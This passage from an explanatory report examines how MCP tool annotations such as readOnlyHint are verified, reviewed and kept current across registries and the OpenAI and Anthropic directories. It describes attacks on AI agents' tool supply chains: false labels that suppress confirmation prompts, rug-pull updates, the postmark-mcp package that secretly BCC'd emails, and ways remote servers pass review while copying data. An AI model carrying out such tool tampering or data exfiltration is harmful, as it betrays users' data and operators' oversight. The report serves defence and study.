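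A verified name in the MCP Registry shows that the publisher controls the name, but not the server. The registry does not check that a remote server's address belongs to whoever listed it. It used to require the address to match the name, but its developers had removed that check by November 2025. The owner of `example.com` can therefore list a server on somebody else's domain, and several publishers can list the same address. An administrator who approves `com.example/agenda` because of its verified name might be approving a connection to a company that nobody has verified.

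The MCP Registry also checks that a package contains the server's name, which only someone able to publish the package could have put there. Checks like this can have bugs. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, records a low-severity flaw, since fixed, that let publishers claim container images they did not control.

OpenAI asks for more before it lists a plugin in the directory that ChatGPT and Codex share. Under its *Remote MCP server review requirements*, developers must verify the personal or business name they publish under, and OpenAI rejects plugins with an unverified name. According to *API Organization Verification*, individuals show a government-issued ID and may have to take a selfie, while businesses give their legal name and official documents, which OpenAI may compare with registration or tax records. Reviewers then compare the verified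 identity with the website, support contact and privacy policy in the listing, according to *Submit plugins*.

The developer also has to prove control of the server's domain. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes a challenge in which the developer places a token from OpenAI on the server's hostname or an eligible parent domain. Moving the server to a different host later means submitting a new plugin. OpenAI thus links a legal person to the server, which the open registry doesn't do for remote servers. Anthropic doesn't require proof of domain ownership for its directory, and says that its "verified" label for connectors isn't a security audit.

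A verified name gives the operator someone to contact, ban or sue. It also makes impersonation harder, but a stranger can still register an official-sounding GitHub account and verify it honestly. The MCP Registry forbids listings that falsely imply an affiliation, but it can enforce this only after someone notices one. A verified name is not evidence of what the software does. The vendor of `format_agenda` could register a company, buy a domain, pass every identity check that OpenAI makes and still copy the appointments.

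### From a trusted vendor to a trusted label

Under MCP's rules, clients should rely on annotations only from trusted servers, and an allowlist is an obvious way to decide which servers those are. But this makes one decision do two jobs. Approval lets the server run, and it also lets the server's `readOnlyHint` switch off confirmation prompts. The second job depends on an argument with four premises:

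1. Identity: the server that answers belongs to the vendor the operator has in mind.
2. Competence: the vendor knows what the tool does and picks the label that describes it.
3. Honesty: the vendor publishes the label it believes to be correct.
4. Control: the code that runs is the code the vendor meant to run.

If all four hold, the label should be true.

Identity is the easiest guarantee to support, using an address rule and a domain check like OpenAI's. It can still fail during approval if an administrator finds a server in a registry and copies an address that belongs to someone else. Taking the address from the vendor's own website mostly prevents this.

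An approved vendor can still mislabel a tool by mistake, because labelling is harder than it looks. OpenAI lists annotations that don't match a tool's behaviour among its common reasons for rejecting plugins, even though developers are supposed to verify their identity before submitting them. For example, a tool that writes logs isn't read-only by OpenAI's definition, and many careful developers would probably get that wrong. A well-known company isn't necessarily better at this than a small one. The person who fills in the label at a large company may not have written the code, and may not know about a crash-reporting library that a colleague added last month.

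A good reputation is some evidence of honesty, since a large vendor has more to lose from a lie. But an honest vendor can still see its data collection differently than its customers do. A vendor that keeps copies of the agendas it formats, to improve the product, may sincerely believe that it sends nothing to outsiders, because it doesn't think of its own servers as outside, even though they are to the operator.

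The objection to the fourth premise is that an attacker who takes over the vendor's domain or package account inherits the operator's trust in the vendor. The name, address and command stay the same, so the client still relies on the labels. Attackers have made approved software malicious in this way. An allowlist may also make approved vendors more attractive targets, because an attacker who breaks into one can reach everyone who approved it.

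All four premises also have to hold at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each holds for 98% of vendors, independently of the others. All four then hold for about 92% of vendors (0.98⁴). If an agent uses tools from ten vendors, the chance that all four hold for every one of them is only about 45% (0.98⁴⁰). The argument from trusted vendors to true labels therefore gets weaker as the list gets longer. Fewer than half of such agents may still have a false label, because a label can happen to be right even when a premise fails.

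The allowlist changes who is likely to be responsible for a false label. An attacker first has to win approval or break into an approved vendor, so a larger share of the remaining errors should be honest mistakes. That makes a vendor's general record of accuracy more informative than it would be on an open market, but it doesn't make the mistakes less harmful. An operator can still let a server run without trusting its labels, and keep the confirmation prompts.

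### What the list costs

Someone has to vet every entry. Cline, another coding agent, advises administrators to review a server's source code, permissions and data access, and to check that it is actively maintained. That is reasonable for five servers but a lot of work for two hundred. If a remote server's code is closed, administrators can't review it and have to judge the vendor by its reputation.

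This hurts small vendors most. A busy administrator will tend to approve familiar companies, and familiarity may have little to do with how well a company labels its tools. Formal checks add more hurdles. OpenAI accepts ID only from supported countries, and it allows only "trusted developers with whom we have an established relationship" to use a separate server address for each customer. Even vendors that qualify can be rejected. In *Completed verification is not recognized by app review*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reported that reviewers had rejected an app because they saw no business name on file, although the account settings had shown the business as approved for about a month.

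All three kinds of entry also identify a whole server, not individual tools. An administrator who approves a calendar server for `list_events` also admits its other tools, which might include one that deletes the calendar or one that emails outsiders. OpenAI's directory is finer-grained because it can hold back a change to one tool while letting through changes to the others. An administrator who wants only some of a server's tools needs a separate control.

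Finally, the list can confuse users. Claude Code sometimes drops a blocked server without telling the user that a policy blocked it, so Anthropic advises administrators to announce new restrictions. A developer whose tool disappears without explanation will probably try to restore it, which takes one edit to a configuration file if the allowlist relies on names.

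## What do marketplaces check before they list a tool?

An operator with two hundred servers to vet may prefer to rely on someone else's review. OpenAI and Anthropic both run directories of third-party tools and review a server's annotations before listing it. OpenAI lists plugins, which can contain an MCP server, a set of written instructions called skills, or both. Anthropic lists connectors, which are MCP servers that work with Claude. For most vendors, these reviews are the closest thing to certification, in which a third party examines a tool's labels and confirms that they are correct.

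### How OpenAI reviews a server

If the vendor of `format_agenda` wanted a place in the directory that ChatGPT and Codex share, it would go through the steps that OpenAI sets out for remote servers:

1. The vendor verifies its identity and uploads a ZIP file with the listing details, any skills and the address of its server.
2. The vendor proves that it controls the server's domain and connects the server, which OpenAI's software then scans for tools.
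3. Automated checks report problems. The vendor has to fix setup and validation errors, but can leave other findings for the review team to consider.
4. The vendor supplies five positive test cases, three negative ones and a video that demonstrates them. If the server needs a login, the vendor also sets up a test account with sample data.
5. The vendor agrees to a set of policy statements and submits the plugin, and OpenAI emails its decision.
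6. After approval, the vendor chooses when to publish.

The scan imports each tool's name, description, schemas and annotations, and reviewers work from that stored copy. OpenAI says it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews", so approval doesn't necessarily mean a person tried the tools.

A positive test case gives a prompt, the tools the agent should call and the result it should get. A negative one gives a request the plugin should not carry out. OpenAI's sample plugin searches and reads notes, and one of its negative cases asks it to delete all the notes. These tests are a good check of whether the model picks the right tool and gets a sensible answer. But a plugin with a false label could pass all eight, because a correct answer doesn't show what else the tool did.

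OpenAI is stricter about missing labels than the MCP standard. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require every tool to set `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` explicitly to true or false, so tools in its directory should not be missing any of these three labels.

For part of 2026, OpenAI also made vendors explain each value in writing. In July, it blocked submissions that lacked a justification for any of the three hints on any tool. In *Unable to Submit MCP Connector for Review*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a vendor with 236 tools reported a form with 708 justification fields. OpenAI's current guidelines drop the requirement, although its page of review requirements still describes it. If the automated review now flags an annotation, the vendor can appeal and explain it.

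The justifications probably did little against dishonest vendors, since someone willing to publish a false label would also write a false justification. They may have helped with honest mistakes, because a developer who has to explain why a tool is read-only might check the code. A justification also never overrode the label. In OpenAI's example, a vendor publishes `readOnlyHint: false` but describes the tool as "functionally read-only". The tool still counts as one that writes, and the vendor has to change the annotation on the server and scan again.

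The vendor does the most thorough check in the process. skills.sh, a site that hosts skills, has a skill for preparing an OpenAI submission. It directs the developer's coding agent to read every tool's code, including any helper functions it calls, compare the side effects with the annotations, and ask the developer before correcting anything. This could well find a crash-reporting library the developer had forgotten. But the check is voluntary, and OpenAI receives the conclusions rather than the code.

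OpenAI does reject plugins over their labels. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, Hyunje_kim describes a plugin that was rejected because one or more annotations did not appear to match a tool's behaviour. The rejection did not name the tool, but the developer guessed that it was one labelled read-only that created a session on the company's server. If that was right, the review caught a real error of a dangerous kind.

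Other developers described the same trouble in replies to an OpenAI forum post, *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*. One reported a fourth rejection of the same app, with a wait of one to two weeks each time and no indication of which annotation was wrong. Another, whose app OpenAI had rejected for failing its test cases, reported finding no log entries suggesting that anyone had tested the server, though the logs may have been incomplete. A vendor who has to guess may keep changing values until a version passes, and those values may still be false. OpenAI's portal now shows findings for each tool separately, which should reduce the guessing.

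### Anthropic lists most connectors without a human test

To list a connector, a vendor enters its server's address in Anthropic's developer portal. The portal loads the server's tools, sorts them into read-only and write tools according to their annotations, and flags any that lack a title or a suitable annotation. The vendor then fills in the listing and answers questions about the service, such as whether the vendor owns the underlying API (the interface through which programs use the service) and whether the connector handles personal health data. The vendor also confirms that it has run every tool itself and accepts seven policy acknowledgements. Anthropic then automatically scans the submission for policy compliance and, by default, lists it as a Community connector.

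Anthropic may escalate connector listings "flagged as highly useful to Claude users" to Verified review, in which reviewers run a functional test of each tool. Vendors can't apply for it, because Anthropic assesses listings for escalation automatically. If the connector needs a login, a reviewer emails the vendor to ask for access.

A functional test mainly shows that a tool works. Every tool has to return a successful response when given valid parameters, and one that returns only "Internal Server Error" fails. Anthropic also requires descriptions to match what the tools do, and a reviewer would presumably notice if calling `list_events` added an event to the calendar.

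Anthropic says it escalates connectors based on their usefulness, which is a sensible use of reviewers' time if the aim is a good directory. Popular connectors also expose the most people when something goes wrong. But a little-used formatter from an unknown vendor could stay at Community indefinitely, and an operator worried about false labels has more reason to suspect it than a popular connector.

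Community status doesn't limit what a connector's tools can do once a user has connected it; they run the same way as a Verified connector's tools. Anthropic says that Claude can use annotations to decide when to ask for confirmation, and that read-only tools can run without a prompt for each call, depending on the settings. So a `readOnlyHint` that no person has tested could remove a prompt, just as one on a Verified connector could. Before the user connects, Claude shows a reminder that Anthropic hasn't reviewed the connector in depth, but the annotation can affect every call afterwards.

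### What "Verified" has meant

Anthropic has changed what it says its Verified label means. In June 2026, it told users in *Connector verification* that it had reviewed connectors with this label "for quality and security". It now says that it has tested their tools "for quality and compatibility" and that the connectors met its directory policy when reviewed. It adds that verification "isn't a security audit or a guarantee of how the connector will perform."

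The new wording fits a functional test much better. The review may have narrowed, or the new wording may just describe the same review more precisely. Either way, an operator who approved a Verified connector in June because Anthropic had reviewed its security should reconsider that decision.

Anthropic also describes the directory as a whole more modestly than it did in July 2025, when it called it "a trusted place to discover quality MCP servers". In April 2026, Anthropic's *Remote MCP Server Submission Guide* asked every vendor whose server needed a login to include test credentials so that reviewers could try all the tools. Anthropic now asks for access only if a connector goes to Verified review, so a Community connector that needs a login can be listed in the directory without Anthropic having used it.

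As of April 2026, Anthropic reported in its directory FAQ that missing tool annotations accounted for 30% of rejections, more than any other cause. This is the only published figure on how often labels lead to rejection. Anthropic gives no figure for false annotations, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of its rejections come from mismatched ones. A low number of rejections for false annotations would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that vendors label their tools accurately or that reviewers rarely catch the ones who don't.

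Some of those vendors may have been trying to comply. The FAQ's own example of a labelled tool is

```json
{
  "name": "read_data",
  "readOnlyHint": true
}
```

In MCP, the hint belongs inside an `annotations` object. The example may be shorthand, but if a developer copied it literally, clients would treat the published tool as having no annotations.

### What a reviewer can see of a remote server

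Neither company asks for the source code of a remote server. OpenAI says it "retains the definition, not a copy of your server implementation". A reviewer therefore has the tool's metadata, the vendor's statements about it, and the results of test calls.

This is enough to find many errors. If `format_agenda` goes through either review while secretly copying events to its vendor, however, each kind of evidence looks fine:

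| Evidence | A false label it could expose | What the reviewer sees for `format_agenda` |
|---|---|---|
| Name, description and schemas | "Read-only" on a tool called `delete_event` | A formatter that takes events and returns a table |
| Response to a test call | "Read-only" on a tool that replies "event created" | The correct table |
| The test account before and after a call | "Read-only" on a tool that quietly adds an event | An unchanged calendar |
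| Privacy policy and other statements | "Read-only" on a tool whose vendor says it stores what users send | Whatever the vendor chose to disclose |

OpenAI rejects plugins that return kinds of user data their privacy policy doesn't mention, and it tells vendors to check their tools' responses for stray session IDs, timestamps and account numbers. A reviewer can find these by reading the output, but the output doesn't reveal data that the tool takes in and keeps. OpenAI forbids hidden side effects, and Anthropic requires descriptions to "precisely match actual functionality". These rules give the companies grounds to remove a plugin or connector once someone discovers that it is secretly copying user data, but they don't help anyone discover it.

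The sample data weakens the test further. A reviewer's test account contains invented appointments, so nobody is harmed or complains when the vendor copies them. The vendor also created the account and can tell which calls come from it.

Docker's catalogue, by contrast, requires an exact commit for every entry, so a reviewer could open that version of the source code and look for the line that sends the agenda elsewhere. The commit doesn't show that anyone has done this, but a reviewer of a closed remote server can't inspect the code at all.

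### Why reading and writing need separate tools

Anthropic has one rule that improves labels without any need to see the code. It rejects any tool that accepts both "safe" and "unsafe" HTTP methods, which are the types of request a program can send to a web service. GET is safe because it requests data and by convention changes nothing, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE are unsafe because they can create, alter or remove things. The rule typically excludes a catch-all tool, perhaps called `api_request`, that takes the method as a parameter and so can read an event in one call and delete it in the next.

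No single annotation describes such a tool well, because a vendor attaches the annotation to the tool and it applies to every call. Write d = 1 for a destructive operation and d = 0 for a harmless one. A label that has to hold for every call must take the worst value:

d(tool) = max(d(operation₁), …, d(operationₙ))

That label is true, but it makes every read look dangerous. For example, an agent might make 95 reads and 5 writes through a calendar server, using a client that skips the prompt for read-only tools and asks before any other call.

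| Design | Needless prompts for reads | Writes without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One tool, labelled read-only | 0 | 5 |
| One tool, labelled as writing | 95 | 0 |
| Two tools, each labelled correctly | 0 | 0 |

Only the third design prompts the user exactly when something is about to change. Anthropic would prefer vendors to go further and provide separate tools for creating, updating and deleting, so that a client can treat adding an event differently from removing one.

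A vendor can't satisfy the rule by explaining in the description which operations are safe. For tools that let the caller write the whole query, Anthropic also requires the description to name the API or link to its documentation. "Makes a request to the API" fails, while a description that names the Slack Web API passes. This lets a reviewer at least look up what the tool can do.

OpenAI handles mixed tools partly through its labelling instructions. A vendor must set `destructiveHint` to true if irreversible outcomes are possible "even in only select modes", the same worst-case rule as the formula. OpenAI's *Define tools* advises vendors to separate reading from writing. The plugin guidelines also prohibit servers from showing reviewers one generic tool that can look up and run operations the reviewers have never seen. Otherwise, a vendor could get one harmless-looking tool through review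 and make all its other operations available through it.

Splitting tools makes the list longer, and models tend to choose worse from longer lists. A dishonest vendor can also still publish a tool called `get_events` that deletes events, because GET is safe only by convention and the code behind it can do anything. The rule mostly helps honest vendors, who can now give each tool a label that is both true and useful.

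### One hint, several definitions

Even a reviewer with the code would need to know what each label means, and the standard and the two directories define them differently. The Model Context Protocol standard distinguishes destructive changes from additive ones. For its directory, OpenAI also considers deletion and overwriting, along with whether the user can undo the action. Anthropic considers whether the tool changes data at all.

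| | `destructiveHint` should be true if the tool … | `openWorldHint` should be true if the tool … |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | may do more than add | deals with an open world of outside entities, rather than a closed domain |
| OpenAI | may delete, overwrite, cancel or revoke something, or do something irreversible | reaches public or open-ended entities, even just to search the web |
| Anthropic | modifies or deletes data | (Anthropic doesn't list this hint among its requirements) |

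For example, `send_email` sends a message to any address. `edit_document` replaces text in a user's private document stored with a cloud service. `create_event` adds an event to the user's own calendar without inviting anyone.

| Tool and hint | MCP | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_email`, destructive | false | true | true in the April guide, unclear now |
| `send_email`, open-world | true | true | not required |
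| `edit_document`, destructive | true | true | true |
| `edit_document`, open-world | depends on the deployment | false | not required |
| `create_event`, destructive | false | false | true in the April guide, unclear now |

By MCP's definition, a vendor can reasonably set `destructiveHint` to false on `send_email`, since sending a message adds something and overwrites nothing. In OpenAI's directory, that value is wrong because nobody can unsend the message. OpenAI's test seems better suited to confirmation prompts, since a user about to email the wrong person cares much more about whether the email can be recalled than about whether stored data will survive.

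`create_event` produces the opposite conflict. MCP and OpenAI both allow `destructiveHint: false` for a tool that only adds data. Anthropic's April guide required `destructiveHint: true` for any tool that created, updated, deleted or sent something, even one that wrote a temporary file. The current checklist mentions only tools that "modify or delete data". Adding an event arguably modifies the calendar, but it doesn't change any existing event. Anthropic asks for either `readOnlyHint: true` or `destructiveHint: true`, and neither fits a purely additive tool well.

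All three definitions agree on how to label `edit_document`, but only if the vendor uses OpenAI's plugin guidelines rather than its *Build an MCP server* page. That page reserves the destructive label for outcomes that are irreversible or difficult to reverse. A vendor whose service keeps old versions of every document could therefore argue that restoring one takes two clicks, and set the hint to false. Under the plugin guidelines, being able to undo an action does not by itself justify setting the hint to false.

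StackOne, which sells connectors to other companies' software, would mislabel this tool by default. It generates annotations from a short list of effects and sets `destructiveHint` to true only when one of those effects is a deletion. If the developer declares an edit as a "write", the hint is therefore false unless the developer overrides it. This method keeps labels consistent, but it also applies one questionable definition to every tool labeled this way.

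### Where does the open world begin?

`openWorldHint` is harder still because MCP doesn't define what counts as "external". `edit_document` could be open-world because the document is stored on somebody else's computer, or closed because only the user can reach it. For its own directory, OpenAI allows false for a tool confined to one private account or workspace, even if another company hosts the service, and notes that "connectivity alone does not determine this value."

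Other vendors take the opposite approach and set `openWorldHint: true` on every tool. Outreach does this because all its MCP tools reach its backend, according to its *Tool Annotations*, and StackOne does it because its tools call outside providers. This is a cautious reading and shouldn't cause a leak. But if every tool has the same value, a client can't use the hint to distinguish a private calendar from a public web search, as an information-flow rule would need to do.

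OpenAI changed its definition of the hint during 2026. In May, OpenAI's *Reference* applied it to tools that publish content or reach outside the current user's account. In August, OpenAI defined it only for write tools, based on whether they could change something publicly visible on the internet, so a read-only web search had no clear value. Under the current guidelines, the hint should be true for read-only web search. A vendor who carefully labelled a search tool in August might now have the wrong label, even though the software hasn't changed.

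In Hyunje_kim's thread, someone who appears to work at OpenAI conceded that the hint "isn't super well-defined" and suggested asking whether anyone other than the current user can see the effects. By that test, posting a Slack message is open-world and updating the user's own daily digest is not. The current guidelines suggest a different test, which is whether the destination is bounded. A tool that can post only within one company's private workspace might then qualify for a value of false, even though colleagues will read the message.

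For the calendar agent, those colleagues are the people who shouldn't learn about the medical appointment. A client that treated `openWorldHint: false` as a sign that private data couldn't reach anyone else would allow the leak, even though a reviewer could defend the label as correct.

A server normally returns the same list of tools to every client, so a vendor who wants to sell in both directories needs one set of values that both companies accept. The more cautious value is usually better because it can only add prompts, but OpenAI's checks could flag a true `destructiveHint` on `create_event` as a mismatch. The vendor also has to pass each review separately, because OpenAI does not accept listings or approvals from Claude's marketplace.

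An operator's rules can work inconsistently when they rely on labels from vendors that use different definitions. For example, the rule "ask the user before any destructive call" would require approval for `send_email` if its vendor had followed OpenAI's definition of "destructive", but not if the vendor had followed MCP's. To avoid this, the operator has to either choose one definition and relabel tools to match, or require approval for every call that isn't read-only.

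## What keeps an approval valid when the tool changes?

A vendor can change a tool the day after a marketplace review ends. Suppose that in June, `format_agenda` only turned events into a table. A reviewer read all of its code and confirmed that its "read-only" label was correct, and the operator approved it. In September, the vendor starts copying the events. The reviewer made no mistake in June, but the agent now relies on a false label.

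Security researchers call a deliberate change of this kind a rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several forms, including rewritten descriptions, a backdoor in the code, a malicious update to a library the code uses, and an address that now leads to someone else's server. A vendor can also make a series of small changes that each look harmless. Whether anyone can notice depends mostly on where the change happens:

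- The vendor can change the declaration, meaning the tool metadata that the server sends out. A client that kept the old copy can compare the two.
- The vendor can change the code in a package that users run on their own machines. The declaration may stay the same, but the new code has to arrive on the user's machine, where someone can inspect it.
- The vendor can change the code behind a remote service and leave the declaration alone. The client may then receive exactly what it received before.

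### How often tools change

Most changes are ordinary maintenance. Postmark, which sends email for other companies' software, launched an MCP server with four tools and had 24 about a year later. An operator who approved the original server had examined at most a sixth of the tools it now offers. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents cope with changing servers, found that by the latest versions, vendors had modified 32.5% of the tools in its initial collection and dropped another 22.1%.

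Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared the published versions of every server in the MCP Registry as of August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51% had changed their description, packages or remote addresses. These servers make up only about 21% of the whole registry, and the most common change was a rewritten description. The 370 servers that moved to a different host while keeping their registry name are more worrying. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a legitimate migration from a takeover.

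*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) used 89 days of registry history to test whether an operator with limited time could catch changed descriptions by rechecking the servers that change most often. The most active 5% of servers produced 61% of the changes. But rechecking the 5% with the most past changes would have caught only about a fifth of the already known servers whose descriptions changed next, because few servers had any past description changes to rank them by. About half of the servers that changed their descriptions were new arrivals with no history at all.

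Bharti recommends rechecking a server as soon as its description changes, and periodically rechecking the whole catalogue in case any changes were missed. In the last 30 days of the study, there were about two description changes a day per 1,000 entries. At that rate, an operator with 200 approved servers would have about three to recheck each week, which seems manageable. However, both studies measured the registry's own short descriptions. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so the text and labels that an agent reads could change more often.

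Servers also disappear. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) scanned the internet for MCP servers in July and found that 41.6% of those confirmed in one scan were gone about three days later. An operator should remove a dead server from the allowlist, since somebody else might register its domain and inherit the approval.

### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that a package called `postmark-mcp` was stealing email. The package let AI agents send email through Postmark and was available on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Koi found that it worked normally through version 1.0.15. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put the developer's address in the BCC field of every email, so the developer received a hidden copy.

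According to Koi, the developer copied code that Postmark had published on GitHub and put it on npm under the same name. Postmark confirmed that it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own server on npm before the incident. It also agreed that the backdoor first appeared in version 1.0.16, after 15 harmless releases.

The number of people affected by the theft is much less clear. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that a fifth of them were in active use. From this it estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and between 3,000 and 15,000 emails were stolen a day, which it called a guess. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts total downloads before removal at just over 1,643, so Koi's weekly figure can't have been typical for long. The downloads also don't each represent a different organisation.

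A correct MCP label would have stayed true after the change in 1.0.16. An honest vendor would label an email tool as one that writes and reaches the outside world, and the tool did both before and after the change. Doshi and colleagues' rule about who may receive an event's details would also have missed the theft if the software enforcing it checked only the recipients in the agent's call, because the package added the extra recipient after that call.

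### Fingerprints and pinned versions

A client can detect a changed declaration by storing a fingerprint of the version that the operator approved. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value, and changing even one character produces a completely different value. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the fingerprint of a tool is

h = SHA-256(canonical(definition))

The canonical form is a standard way of writing the definition, for example with its fields in alphabetical order, so trivial differences don't change the fingerprint. This step is easy to get wrong. Bharti describes a checker that falsely reported 34 of 781 descriptions as changed because it hadn't stripped the spaces that another program stripped before hashing.

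Suppose a client stores fingerprints for a remote version of `format_agenda`. The values here are invented and shortened.

| Month | Description | What the remote code does | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | "Format events as a table" | Returns a table | `3fa9…` |
| August | "Format events as a table or list" | Returns a table or list | `b07c…` |
| September | "Format events as a table or list" | Returns a table or list, and copies the events | `b07c…` |

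The client raises an alarm in August, over a harmless new feature, and none in September, when the theft begins.

Packages are easier to protect because the operator can fingerprint the code itself. The simplest method is to pin a version, for example by starting the server with `npx -y agenda-tools@2.3.1`. This works only if nobody can publish different code under the same version number. According to Daniel Vaughan's *MCP Server Versioning and Backwards Compatibility* (2026), the MCP Registry makes version numbers permanent once published and prohibits ranges such as `1.x`. An operator who doesn't want to rely on a registry's rules can store a hash of the package file and refuse to run any file that doesn't match it.

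Pinning `postmark-mcp` to version 1.0.15 would have kept out the backdoor added in 1.0.16. A fingerprint of the tool's definition probably wouldn't have, since Koi reported that the backdoor was the only change. But pinning blocks security fixes too, so the operator eventually has to approve a newer version. Someone then has to compare the old code with the new, and in this case would have had to notice a single addition on line 231.

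A tool pinned to one version can still change its behaviour. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven of the tools began to give different responses although their version numbers had not changed. This can happen when a package calls an outside web service or always installs the newest release of a library. To prevent library changes, an operator has to pin every library too, but pinning cannot stop an outside service from changing.

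Kraishan suggests that clients record a server's host and package fingerprints at the first connection and warn the user if they later change. This needs no cooperation from vendors or the registry, and it would expose a server that moved to a new host without notice. It would not protect against a server that was malicious from the start, because the client would record the malicious version's fingerprints as the baseline.

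### OpenAI's continuous review

OpenAI goes on checking the tool definitions of plugins in its directory after publication. Its software periodically fetches the tool list from each vendor's server and compares the descriptions, schemas and annotations with the published ones. The outcome depends on what the vendor has done:

| Change on the server | What users get |
|---|---|
| The vendor deletes a tool | OpenAI removes it as soon as a scan detects the deletion, without further checks |
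| The vendor adds a tool | Nothing new until the tool passes automated checks |
| The vendor changes a tool | The old definition, until the new one passes and replaces it automatically |

In OpenAI's example, the vendor of a notes plugin adds `create_note`, gives `search` an option to look in one folder, and deletes `archive_note`. The next scan removes `archive_note` immediately. If `create_note` passes its checks but the new `search` does not, users get `create_note` and keep the old `search`. An unfinished check doesn't count as a pass, even if it has found no problems so far.

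This is a strong defence against changed declarations, because users keep the old ones unless the new ones pass. A vendor can't get an innocent description approved and then add instructions for the model the following week, or switch `readOnlyHint` from false to true after publication. Honest vendors also don't have to make a full new submission whenever they correct a sentence.

It offers much less protection against changes to the code, which OpenAI doesn't hold. Every call still goes to the vendor's live server, so changes there take effect before a scan can find them. Vendors don't have to tell OpenAI about a server-only change that keeps to the published definition. After the vendor of `format_agenda` began copying events in September, the next scan would find the same definition and leave everything in place.

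Holding back a changed definition can also leave a label wrong even when the vendor is honest. Suppose the vendor of `format_agenda` adds a feature that saves each table to a shared folder, and sets `readOnlyHint` to false the same day it releases the code. The new code runs immediately, but the published label stays "read-only" until a scan finds the new label and the checks finish. Until then, a client that skips prompts for read-only tools won't ask the user before the tool saves a table. If the checks flag the update, the false label could last much longer.

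OpenAI tells vendors to keep the server compatible with the published definition while an update is waiting. For labels, this means a vendor making a tool riskier should publish the more cautious label first, wait until users have it, and then release the code. A vendor making a tool safer should release the code before the new label. In both cases, any mismatch between label and code during the change can only cause extra prompts.

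### Comparing behaviour

If the declaration of a remote tool stays the same, a client can still compare what the tool does with what it used to do. ProbeID, the system that Chen and colleagues built, does this in four steps:

1. When the operator approves a tool, ProbeID sends it a large set of valid inputs and stores the responses.
2. Before the agent uses the tool, ProbeID secretly picks some of those inputs and sends them again.
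3. It removes details that normally vary, such as timestamps, and measures how far the new responses differ from the stored ones.
4. If the average difference is above a threshold, it refuses to confirm that this is the same tool.

Chen and colleagues tested this by secretly replacing tools. For eight tools, the stored inputs could trigger the altered behaviour, and a check with 32 random inputs wrongly accepted the replacement in 0.6% of trials. For two others, none of the stored inputs triggered the altered behaviour, and the check accepted the replacement every time. When an agent worked through 16 tasks with some of its tools replaced, the checks cut the number of tasks with corrupted data from 15 to 9.

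Chen and colleagues say their method can't detect data theft that leaves the tool's responses unchanged. It would therefore miss the September version of `format_agenda`, which still returns a perfect table. Probing is also better suited to tools that read data than to tools that write it, because each test of an email tool might send an email. Still, it can expose some changes in a tool's behavior that a fingerprint of its definition can't, because the definition stays the same. Better evidence about a remote server would have to come from inside it, for example from hardware that attests which code is running.

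### Signed definitions

A fingerprint can show that a definition changed, but not who changed it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an Enhanced Tool Definition Interface that would add digital signatures to MCP to show who made the change. The vendor would sign each definition with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key could check that the vendor signed exactly that text.

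The definition would include a version number and the permissions that the tool needs. On receiving it, the client would:

1. check the signature, and reject the tool if it is invalid;
2. look up the version that the user approved earlier;
3. ask the user again if the version is newer, or if the number is the same but the fingerprint differs;
4. store the new fingerprint, version and permissions if the user agrees.

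If vendors signed their tool definitions, an attacker who took over a vendor's domain but not its private key could no longer publish a convincing new definition. Signing would give better evidence of the vendor's identity, which an allowlist takes largely on trust. It wouldn't make the labels more accurate, since a dishonest vendor could still sign a false one.

Bhatt and colleagues also want signed definitions to stop rug pulls, but signing may not catch the attack in their own example. A tool called "Daily Wallpaper" changes the user's desktop picture. Weeks after approval, its provider alters the code so that it also searches the user's documents for financial files and uploads them, but keeps calling it version 1.0. Since the definition hasn't changed, the signature is still valid and the fingerprint still matches. The proposal lets vendors include a fingerprint of the tool's API contract,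 a formal description of the requests its backend accepts. That would expose a changed interface, but the wallpaper tool could steal files without changing its interface.

If users must approve every new version, they could tire of the requests, as they do of prompts for tool calls, because honest vendors keep correcting descriptions and adding features. A client could ask less often by automatically accepting changes that make annotations more cautious, such as `readOnlyHint` going from true to false. A new description would still need some check, because it might contain instructions aimed at the model.

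MCP hasn't adopted ETDI or anything equivalent. A separate proposal, SEP-1766, would require servers to publish a SHA-256 fingerprint for every tool. MCP Hangar, a project that manages MCP servers, listed the proposal as still open on 1 May in its design record *ADR-004* (2026), and had already built the core of it for its own users. In late November, MCP's index of accepted and final proposals contained nothing on signed or fingerprinted tool definitions, and they aren't among the priorities in its 16 November roadmap. The next MCP release is due on 30 March 2027.

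The standard does help clients keep up with vendors who announce their changes. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes notifications that tell subscribed clients when a server's tool list has changed, which supplement the time limit on saved lists. The November roadmap adds plans for ETags, short version markers that web servers attach to their responses. The server supplies all of these, so a vendor who wants to hide a change can leave them unchanged.

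Some developers have built signing outside the standard. Sharif describes signed and pinned tool definitions in an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. The open-source project Assay has a format that holds a definition's fingerprint, the signature, the signing date and the key. It can also record the fingerprint with each decision about a tool call, so an auditor can later establish which definition applied. The project warns that this doesn't make the tool safe or prove anything about its implementation. These formats can only protect users whose clients check them, and Bhatt and colleagues named adoption by vendors and clients as one of the main obstacles to their own proposal.

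### What a certificate would need to contain

All of these methods detect that something has changed, or fail to. None of them establishes that a label was right in the first place, which is the purpose of certification. For a certificate to stay useful as tools change, an operator has to be able to work out exactly what it covers. An invented one for the packaged version of `format_agenda` might look like this:

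```json
{
  "subject": {
    "package": "agenda-tools",
    "version": "2.3.1",
    "sha256": "91c4…"
  },
  "labels": {
    "format_agenda": { "readOnlyHint": true, "openWorldHint": false }
  },
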